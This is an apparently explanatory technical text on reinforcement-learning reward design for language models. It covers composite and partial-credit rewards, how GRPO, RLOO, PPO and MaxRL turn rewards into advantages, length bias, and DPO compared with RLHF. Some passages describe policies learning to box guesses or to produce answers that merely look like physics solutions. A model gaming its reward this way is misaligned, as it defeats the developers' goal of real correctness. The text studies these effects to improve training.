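Developers often want a response to be correct, to follow a format and to be reasonably short. The simplest way to reward all three is with a weighted sum. For example, the reward might be 0.4 for a correct answer, plus 0.6 for putting the answer in a box, minus 0.004 per token.

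| Response | Correctness | Format | Length | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed, 30 tokens | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.12 | 0.88 | +0.46 |
| Correct, not boxed, 30 tokens | 0.4 | 0 | −0.12 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| Wrong, boxed, 10 tokens | 0 | 0.6 | −0.04 | 0.56 | +0.14 |
| Wrong, not boxed, 10 tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.46 |

The update makes the boxed wrong answer more likely and the unboxed correct one less likely. This may be temporary where the correct boxed answer still scores highest, but on harder problems the length penalty can make guessing the better policy. The penalty subtracts 0.004 per extra token, and raising the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point adds 0.4 × 0.01, also 0.004, to the expected reward. Each extra token of working therefore has to raise the chance of success by at least one percentage point to offset the penalty. If a solution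 needs more than 100 extra tokens, boxing a guess gives a higher expected reward, even when the working would guarantee the right answer.

The reward weights also don't show which terms affect the update. Once every rollout has a boxed answer, the format bonus is the same for all of them and the baseline removes it. On a problem that the policy never solves, correctness is constant, so only format and length affect the update. One remedy is to give the format bonus only when the answer is correct, but then the hardest problems provide no signal.

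In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained a Llama and a Qwen model to turn descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward combined scores for valid syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. Across 48 configurations, equal weights worked best. Giving one quality more weight didn't improve that quality, and sometimes made the policy collapse into a narrow range of poor diagrams. A penalty for invalid diagrams was essential for the Qwen model but had no measurable effect on the Llama model, so a reward that works well for one starting model may not suit another.

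Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, compared a composite reward with a plain correctness check on olympiad-style physics problems. The composite added terms for answer format, consistent units, well-formed symbols and conservation laws, and clipped the total to between −1 and 1. After equal numbers of training steps, the model trained with the plain check scored higher on three of four open-ended benchmarks, by up to 8.9 points, and tied on the fourth. Yang thinks the extra terms mainly changed how wrong answers ranked against each other, which rewarded answers for looking like physics solutions. The comparison comes from a single researcher and covers one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of terms, so it doesn't rule out that a better-designed composite would work.

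### Credit for passing some of the tests

Partial credit seems safer in programming, where it comes from the same tests as full credit. A program that passes nine tests out of ten gets 0.9 instead of zero, so hard problems can provide a signal before the policy solves any of them. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with all-or-nothing credit. "Pass rate" here means the share of tests that one program passes, not the policy's chance of solving a problem.

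They trained three open models on about 3,500 problems for 768 updates, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They also trained one of the models with RLOO instead of GRPO. The table gives the final scores on 403 test problems, where a solution must pass every test to count as correct.

| Model and optimizer | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, share of tests |
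|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

On single attempts, partial credit ended about level with all-or-nothing credit in three comparisons and lower in the fourth. With 16 attempts, it was lower in all four. Giving harder tests more weight, or switching to all-or-nothing credit after a third of the run, didn't produce a consistent advantage either.

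The partial scores varied a good deal, so a lack of signal isn't the explanation. Li and colleagues looked at 392 problems for which none of the 16 rollouts passed every test. They made one small trial update on each and found that it barely raised the likelihood of a known correct solution. The number of tests passed was a poor guide to how close a program was to being right. In one case, a brute-force program that passed 84% of the tests before running out of time scored higher than a program with a better approach and a fixable bug. On 57% of the 392 problems, the update reinforced at least one program with an unpromising approach while discouraging at least one near miss. A language model sorted the programs into these two kinds, so that percentage depends on its judgment.

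Early in training, however, partial credit looked clearly better under GRPO. Someone who stopped training then would probably have concluded that it was the better reward. The early advantage was much smaller under RLOO.

The likely reason is that GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and RLOO doesn't. Suppose four programs pass 10%, 10%, 10% and 20% of the tests. GRPO gives the last one an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had passed every test and the others none. RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others, gives it +0.1 in the first case and +1 in the second. GRPO can therefore make as large an update for a small difference in partial credit as for a large one.

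Li and colleagues call this explanation plausible, and their design supports it. They used each batch for only one update, so the two optimizers differed only in how they calculated advantages. With 16 rollouts, RLOO's advantages are 16/15 times GRPO's before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Apart from chance, only that division can explain the smaller speed-up with RLOO, but the experiment doesn't show whether the division helped by amplifying partial credit.

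The early gain therefore depended on the optimizer as well as on partial credit. Partial credit produced no lasting gain under either optimizer, which makes that a safer conclusion about the reward. But the RLOO comparison used only one model, and both optimizers compute their baselines from the group's own rewards. PPO instead trains a separate network to predict rewards, so partial credit might affect it differently.

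## How optimizers reshape the reward

The early speed-up that Li and colleagues measured from partial credit depended on how the optimizer turned rewards into advantages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, defines a training algorithm as the step that turns a reward into a *gradient coefficient*, the number that multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability. This coefficient is the advantage multiplied by any further scaling in the loss. Optimizers compute it differently, and some of these differences amount to training on a different reward.

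### From rewards to advantages

Suppose the policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt. Their rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$.

| Optimizer | Advantage of response $i$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $r_i-b$ | The baseline $b$ is a running average of rewards over training, or zero in the plainest version. |
| RLOO | $r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$ | The baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. |
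| PPO | $r_i-V(x,y_{i,<t})$ | A second network, the value function $V$, predicts the final reward before each token $t$. |
| GRPO | $(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma_r$ | The advantage is the distance from the group's mean, in standard deviations. |
| Rejection sampling | $G\,r_i/K$ | With 0/1 rewards, training imitates the $K$ correct responses equally and ignores the rest. |

PPO needs the most components. $V$ is usually a language model about as large as the policy, so a run may have to hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and $V$. But $V$ lets PPO give every token its own advantage. In the polished wrong answer to 17 × 24, the chance of success went from 50% to 80%, 5% and finally zero. If $V$ predicts these chances exactly, the formula in the table gives the three steps advantages of −0.50, −0.80 and −0.05. The first step is correct but still gets a penalty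 because the response eventually failed. PPO can instead compare each prediction with the next one, which reproduces the step-level credits of +0.30, −0.75 and −0.05. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the mix of the two methods, where 1 uses the final reward and 0 uses neighbouring predictions.

The version with $\lambda=0$ assigns blame better in this example, but it depends entirely on $V$. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a $V$ that is accurate at every token. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Llama-7B models against a preference reward model. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ was lowered to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They argue that a pretrained policy already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradients are fairly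 stable and the harm from errors in $V$ outweighs the benefit of its noise reduction.

PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. For each token, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.50 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.60. If its advantage is negative, it stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.40. GRPO uses the same rule. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when every ratio is 1, and *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time and that removing it hardly affected learning.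 However, one explanation of why some models improve on random rewards involves clipping.

GRPO removes the value function $V$ but still needs a reward model or some other source of scores. *λ-GRPO* (2025) and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) both describe GRPO as needing no reward model, which confuses the optimizer with the correctness rewards that developers often pair with it. *DeepSeekMath* trained a reward model for its own GRPO runs. Its comparison of GRPO with rejection sampling therefore changed both the optimizer and the reward signal, because rejection sampling used the correctness rule directly.

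### Four rewards under GRPO

Suppose one response in a group of four is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. If the correct response earned 100 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation would also be 100 times larger, so the advantages would be the same.

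| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, and −0.33 three times | +1.73, and −0.58 three times |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | +100, and −33.3 three times | +1.73, and −0.58 three times |
| 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | +0.10, and −0.03 three times | +1.73, and −0.58 three times |

As with partial credit, dividing by the standard deviation erases how much better the best response was. The four rewards in the third row could be scores from a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means people would prefer the first response to any one of the others only about 52.5% of the time. GRPO still reinforces the first response as strongly as one that everyone would prefer.

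This happens in practice with preference rewards. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained Llama and Qwen models with GRPO on about 7,500 real user requests, using a reward model fitted to human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* argues that GRPO suits such reward models because they learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. That is a good reason to subtract the group's mean, since scores have no common zero across prompts, but not to divide by the standard deviation, because the size of the gap between two scores is informative.

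GRPO divides out the range of the scores and adds the KL penalty separately in the loss, so doubling every score changes nothing. This is useful in practice because under REINFORCE, a reward model with a wider range of scores weakens the penalty. But under GRPO, the balance between reward and penalty varies from prompt to prompt. The penalty is weakest relative to the original scores where those scores differ least. In the third row, for example, GRPO multiplies the differences in score by about 23 and leaves the penalty unchanged.

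Developers can avoid this variation by dividing all the advantages by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which keeps their proportions across prompts the same.

### Different functions of the pass rate

Correctness rewards are always 0 or 1, so GRPO can't confuse a small difference in quality with a large one. But the standard deviation still depends on how many responses in the group are correct. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what this does to training. Several optimizers, they show, follow the gradient of

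$$J_h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p_\theta(x))\big]$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the pass rate on prompt $x$, and $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the optimizer. For REINFORCE, $h(p)=p$. For rejection sampling it is close to $\log p$, and for GRPO it is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt p$.

The proof looks at one response at a time. Let $s$ be the number of correct responses among the other $G-1$, and suppose the optimizer gives response $i$ an advantage of $b_s$ if it is correct and $a_s$ if it is wrong. The policy samples response $i$ independently of the others, so for a given $s$ its average contribution to the update is

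$$b_s\nabla p+a_s\nabla(1-p)=(b_s-a_s)\nabla p$$

The equality holds because any probability that correct responses gain must come from wrong ones. The number $s$ follows a binomial distribution, and averaging over it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]\;\propto\; w(p)\,\nabla p,\qquad w(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}$$

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of a function $h(p)$ whose derivative is $w(p)$. In each of these methods, a correct response gets a higher advantage than a wrong one, so $w$ is positive and $h$ is increasing.

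REINFORCE without a baseline has $b_s=1$ and $a_s=0$, which gives every prompt a weight of 1. RLOO subtracts the same baseline whether response $i$ is correct or wrong, so $b_s-a_s$ is still 1. Rejection sampling has $b_s=G/(s+1)$ and $a_s=0$, so its weight is $(1-(1-p)^G)/p$. As the group grows, this approaches $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$. In a very large group, GRPO's weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

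| Optimizer | Weight at $p=0.01$ | At $p=0.5$ | At $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE and RLOO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large group | 10 | 2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Rejection sampling, very large group | 100 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Rejection sampling, 16 rollouts | 14.9 | 2 | 1.1 |

The rows for 16 rollouts come from putting $G=16$ into the exact formula. They are much less extreme at low pass rates because a small group estimates those rates poorly. When one response in 16 is correct, GRPO computes the same advantages whether the true pass rate is 6% or 1%. With groups of four, GRPO's weight stays between about 1.6 and 1.7 at every pass rate, so it is nearly the same as REINFORCE with a larger step size. GRPO code also adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that increasing this constant also moves GRPO towards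 REINFORCE.

These weights multiply $\nabla p$, which is small on very hard prompts because it contains the factor $p(1-p)$. Suppose the average gradients for correct and wrong responses differ by the same amount on every prompt. REINFORCE's expected update is then 25 times smaller at a pass rate of 1% than at 50%. With very large groups, GRPO's update is five times smaller at 1% than at 50%, while the update from training on $\log p$ is twice as large. GRPO therefore gives hard prompts more relative weight than REINFORCE does, but its updates are still largest on prompts that the policy solves about half the time.

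### When the choice of function matters

All these functions increase with $p$, so they all reach their maximum when the policy is always correct. If the network is expressive enough to be always correct on every prompt, the optimizers share the same set of optimal policies. Davis and Recht compare choosing a function to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which lead to the same boundary when the data are cleanly separable. They see no reason to prefer any particular $h$ over plain $p$, and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

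With a single prompt, the choice of $h$ affects only the speed of training. With many prompts and a network that can't master all of them, it affects which prompts the policy gives up on. Suppose a small network can reach only three policies, with these invented pass rates on an easy prompt and a hard one:

| Policy | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average of $p$ | Average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | Average of $\log p$ |
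|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | **0.455** | 1.35 | −2.36 |
| B | 65% | 20% | 0.425 | **1.40** | −1.02 |
| C | 45% | 35% | 0.400 | 1.37 | **−0.92** |

With the same verifier and prompts, policy A is best under REINFORCE's objective, B under GRPO's and C under rejection sampling's, at least with very large groups. A is the best choice for a developer who wants the most correct answers on single attempts, since the average of $p$ measures exactly that. A developer who can draw many samples and check them would do better with C.

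With a KL penalty, the objectives $p$ and $\log p$ also have different optima. If the reference model's pass rate is 10% and $\beta=0.5$, the optimal pass rate is 45% for $p$ and 68% for $\log p$. The optimum for $\log p$ is higher because $\log p$ increases faster than $p$ when $p$ is below 1.

The weight depends on how often the current policy succeeds, so a verifier given only one response can't compute it. It therefore belongs to the optimizer rather than the reward signal, even though it changes the objective. Developers can also choose the function $h$ first and derive the optimizer from it. Davis and Recht do this by setting $b_s-a_s$ to the derivative of $h$ at $s/(G-1)$. For instance, dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximizes the log-odds of a correct answer.

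### Training on the logarithm

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that $\log p$ is the right choice. Ordinary classifiers learn by maximizing the log-probability of the correct label. A language model that reasons before it answers also has some probability $p$ of being correct, but nobody can compute it exactly because that would require summing over every possible chain of thought. They see maximizing the expected reward as a workaround.

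Their argument uses the series

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

For a prompt with success probability $p$, $\log p = -\sum_{k \ge 1} (1-p)^k/k$, where $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Training on $\log p$ therefore improves success over many attempts as well as on one. REINFORCE optimizes only the first term, which corresponds to pass@1. Rejection sampling averages the log-probability gradients of the correct responses in a group of $G$, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the first $G$ terms. Increasing $G$ therefore changes the objective in rejection sampling, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces noise.

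MaxRL also subtracts a baseline and skips groups without a correct response. Its advantage is $(r_i-\bar r)/\bar r$, so GRPO code needs only a one-line change to divide by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. The group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0 gets advantages of +3, −1, −1 and −1. Because MaxRL skips groups without a correct response, it follows the first $G-1$ terms instead of $G$.

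Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could compute $\log p$ exactly. REINFORCE made almost no progress from a low starting pass rate, even with many rollouts, while MaxRL did nearly as well as ordinary classifier training. They then trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

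Repeated training on a fixed set of problems gave a similar result, but more slowly. A model with 360 million parameters, trained on GSM8K with RLOO or GRPO, reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook both methods after about 30 passes and kept improving. Its pass@k also fell much less than theirs.

The largest runs used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in 7 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL matched GRPO's performance using 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples.

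Yue and colleagues found that training with correctness rewards narrows the range of problems a model can solve. If weighting the same rewards differently largely prevents this, as these results suggest, the optimizer causes part of the narrowing. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that the cause is the extra weight GRPO gives to prompts the policy nearly always solves, but they leave investigating this to later work.

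The theoretical case for $\log p$ is weaker than the analogy with classifiers suggests, because Davis and Recht point out that it has a natural interpretation as maximum likelihood only when a prompt has a single correct response. A mathematics problem has one answer but many valid solutions, so whether it meets this condition depends on whether the response is the final answer or the whole solution. The large weight on hard prompts can also amplify the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier accepts 1% of the responses to a prompt that the policy can't solve, all of those acceptances are errors, and MaxRL reinforces them far more strongly than REINFORCE does.

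Other evidence on normalization is mixed. Khatri and colleagues saw little difference between three ways of normalizing advantages. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on problems that the model sets itself, divides by the mean, as MaxRL does. Early runs showed no large or consistent difference between this and dividing by the standard deviation, but they weren't a controlled comparison. MaxRL's tests used exact 0/1 rewards and fresh rollouts for every update, and it isn't yet clear how well the gains carry over to larger models.

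With limited rollouts, MaxRL also gives the hardest prompts much less weight than its target, $\log p$, requires. At a pass rate of 1%, 16 rollouts give about 14% of that weight. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving harder prompts a larger share of a fixed rollout budget, and reports better pass@k than MaxRL on mazes and mathematics. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) instead adds a temperature setting that moves the weights gradually from REINFORCE's to MaxRL's.

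### Pressure on length without a length reward

GRPO contains a second division, by the number of tokens in the response. Its loss averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group, so for a response of $|y_i|$ tokens the update is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Suppose a group contains two correct and two wrong responses, and each pair has one response of 100 tokens and one of 400. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. Dividing by response length gives each token a weight of +0.01 in the short correct response, +0.0025 in the long correct one, −0.01 in the short wrong one and −0.0025 in the long wrong one. Training therefore reinforces each token of the short correct response more strongly than each token of the long one, and discourages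 each token of the long wrong response less than each token of the short one, even though both wrong responses received the same reward.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without earlier supervised fine-tuning. In a well-known result, the model's responses grew steadily longer during training. Liu and colleagues argue that some of this growth may come from the division by length, which lowers the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Many people had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully.

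Dr. GRPO changes GRPO by dividing each response's loss by a constant instead of the response's length, and by not dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from clipping and a constant factor, it is the same as RLOO. The paper that introduced it compared the two versions of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using mathematics questions and a 0/1 reward for the final answer. Response length and reward rose together at first under both optimizers. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks, with similar accuracy. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed the same difference.

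So the reward can't explain the extra length, which appeared under only one optimizer. The early growth in length occurred under both and could still reflect useful reasoning. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to hard questions, whose wrong answers may be unusually long. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers separate evidence that wrong answers drive the effect. In its experiments, a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

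You can't tell from an optimizer's name whether a run has this bias. PPO's published formula sums over tokens without dividing by length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's. Some of this code was older than GRPO. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless.

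DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as the formula in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) shows. In the example, that total is 1,000, so every token has a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, whatever the length of its response. The long wrong answer no longer gets a smaller penalty per token. But a group of long responses still has a smaller weight per token than a group of short ones, so prompts that need long solutions count for less than they would under Dr. GRPO.

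## Direct preference optimization

PPO, GRPO and RLOO all need a score for every response the policy samples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy on a fixed set of response pairs, each with a label for the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method from the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF. The reward signal and the optimizer are hardest to separate in DPO, because a single loss both fits an implicit reward to the labels and trains the policy.

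### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

The optimum of the KL-penalized objective gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues solve the same formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Substituting the policy being trained for $\pi^*$ turns the usual loss for a reward model into a loss for the policy:

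$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The *implicit reward* is $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is positive for responses that training has made more likely than they were in the reference model. Under mild conditions, any reward function differs from one of this form only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

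A gradient step on one pair is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO gradient looks like a policy-gradient update on two rollouts with equal and opposite advantages, but the responses come from the dataset and their weight changes during training. The weight is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair contrary to its preference label, and it shrinks as the policy learns the labeled order. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate.

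A developer using DPO can still change where the labels come from. To use the 408 check, they could sample several responses in advance and pair correct ones with wrong ones. *OffSeeker* (2026) does something similar for agents that carry out long research tasks. It scores several attempts at each task and pairs the two best with the two worst, which gives about 21,000 pairs after filtering. The pairs keep only the order of the scores, and a prompt on which all attempts score the same gives no pairs. A developer who wants to switch to PPO has to add a reward model or some other scorer.

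### One pair in numbers

Suppose an annotator prefers the explained answer to 17 × 24 over the polished wrong one. In this invented example, the reference model assigns the two answers probabilities of 2% and 4%, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. After some updates, the policy assigns the answers probabilities of 3% and 2%. Their implicit rewards are now $0.5\ln 1.5\approx 0.20$ and $0.5\ln 0.5\approx -0.35$, a margin of 0.55. The predicted chance has risen to 63%, and the loss has fallen to 0.46.

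If many annotators label this pair and 73% choose the explained answer, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1. Reaching that margin means multiplying the odds of the explained answer against the wrong one by $e^{1/\beta}\approx 7.4$. RLHF has the same target, because a reward model fitted to these labels would give scores that differ by 1, and the KL-penalized optimum for those scores also multiplies the odds by 7.4.

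The loss depends only on the odds, though, and very different policies can have the same odds.

| | Explained, correct | Polished, wrong | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 4% | 94% | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 3% | 2% | 95% | 0.46 |
| Policy B | 6% | 4% | 90% | 0.46 |
| Policy C | 1% | 0.67% | 98.3% | 0.46 |

Policy C gives the preferred answer half as often as the reference model does. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that DPO doesn't explicitly require the preferred answer to become more likely, and that the margin can grow while both answers' probabilities fall. The loss on this pair also doesn't depend on how the policy distributes the remaining 98.3% of its probability among other responses.

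When a pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. With unanimous labels, a reward model's loss also keeps falling as the gap between its scores grows, but a trained reward model gives finite scores, and the KL penalty then limits how far the policy moves. DPO relies on early stopping and on the model weights shared across pairs to limit this movement.

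### When DPO and RLHF should agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under ideal conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of reward functions, the policy must be able to represent the optimum, and training must find the exact optimum of each loss. Under these conditions, both methods fit the Bradley-Terry model to the same comparisons, and the best fit is the same whether it is written as a reward or as a policy.

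If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model tend to fail in the same cases. With cyclic preferences, for example, both leave the policy at the reference model. RLHF users can replace the reward model with another kind of judge, whereas DPO's derivation assumes that choices depend only on reward differences.

The methods can produce different policies when the network can't represent the optimal one. Suppose a prompt has three responses with true rewards of 2, 0 and −3. The reference model assigns each a probability of 1/3, $\beta$ is 1, annotators compare all three pairs equally often, and the network can represent only two policies, P and Q.

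| | Good | Middling | Bad | RLHF objective (higher is better) | DPO loss per pair (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| Policy P | 88% | 6% | 6% | **0.93** | 0.39 |
| Policy Q | 65% | 33% | 2% | 0.87 | **0.25** |

RLHF with an accurate reward model chooses P, and DPO chooses Q. DPO rejects P because P doesn't distinguish the middling response from the bad one, and DPO's loss counts that pair as heavily as the others even though P seldom produces either response. DPO's choice also depends on how often annotators compared each pair, since each pair's error is weighted by that number in the analysis in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025). If four out of five comparisons were between the good and middling responses, DPO would choose P as well.

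In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out the possible cases, assuming unlimited data and exact training. They measure a policy by the KL-penalized objective under the true reward.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
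| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

In theory, RLHF and DPO should perform equally well if the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limitations. Experiments tested the theory's predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using another model as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when the policy was weakened by freezing half of its layers. When the reward model was weakened instead, DPO did better. In these runs, DPO used new pairs labelled by the true reward, which a developer with a fixed dataset doesn't have.

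The pairs must also cover the responses that could gain probability during training. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a counterexample with three responses, where the reference model never produces the third. If the only comparison prefers the first response to the second, a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, because the second response's zero probability makes the margin infinite and no comparison involves the third. PPO can't produce this policy because the KL penalty keeps the third response's probability at zero. Real language models give almost every response some probability, so in practice this failure is milder and resembles policy C in the earlier table, which moves probability to responses that nobody compared.

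Finally, data are limited, and DPO can need more comparisons than a reward model. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$ once $n$ is large. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because a policy chooses its first token before it has written the second, so it has to learn what each first token is likely to lead to. This depends on the reference model and mixes in features that don't affect the reward. The better rate requires an estimator that exploits the small number of relevant features, and the guarantee for a version that is quick to compute is much weaker. Shi and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models needed fewer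 comparisons than DPO to learn the preferences in a real safety dataset.

### Early comparisons with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as PPO or better. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above a human-written summary about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. When the same policies summarized news articles, the win rate was 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

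Shi and colleagues attribute an early win for DPO to a weak reward model, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a test on film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than even a version of PPO that used the classifier directly. PPO must have fallen well short of its optimum there, so the comparison partly tested how well the researchers could run PPO.

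Ivison, Wang and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn. They evaluated every model on the same 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

"Unpacking DPO and PPO" ran DPO on 14 public preference datasets. The average benchmark score ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots, to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, whose responses and ratings come from language models. UltraFeedback rates several qualities of each response separately. Averaging those ratings worked slightly better than using its single overall score, which gave 60.3 on the same responses.

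They then trained DPO and PPO on the same preference data from five of these sources, with at most 60,908 pairs from each. They trained PPO's reward model only on those pairs and ran PPO only on the prompts from those pairs. The last four columns give PPO's score minus DPO's.

| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
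| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
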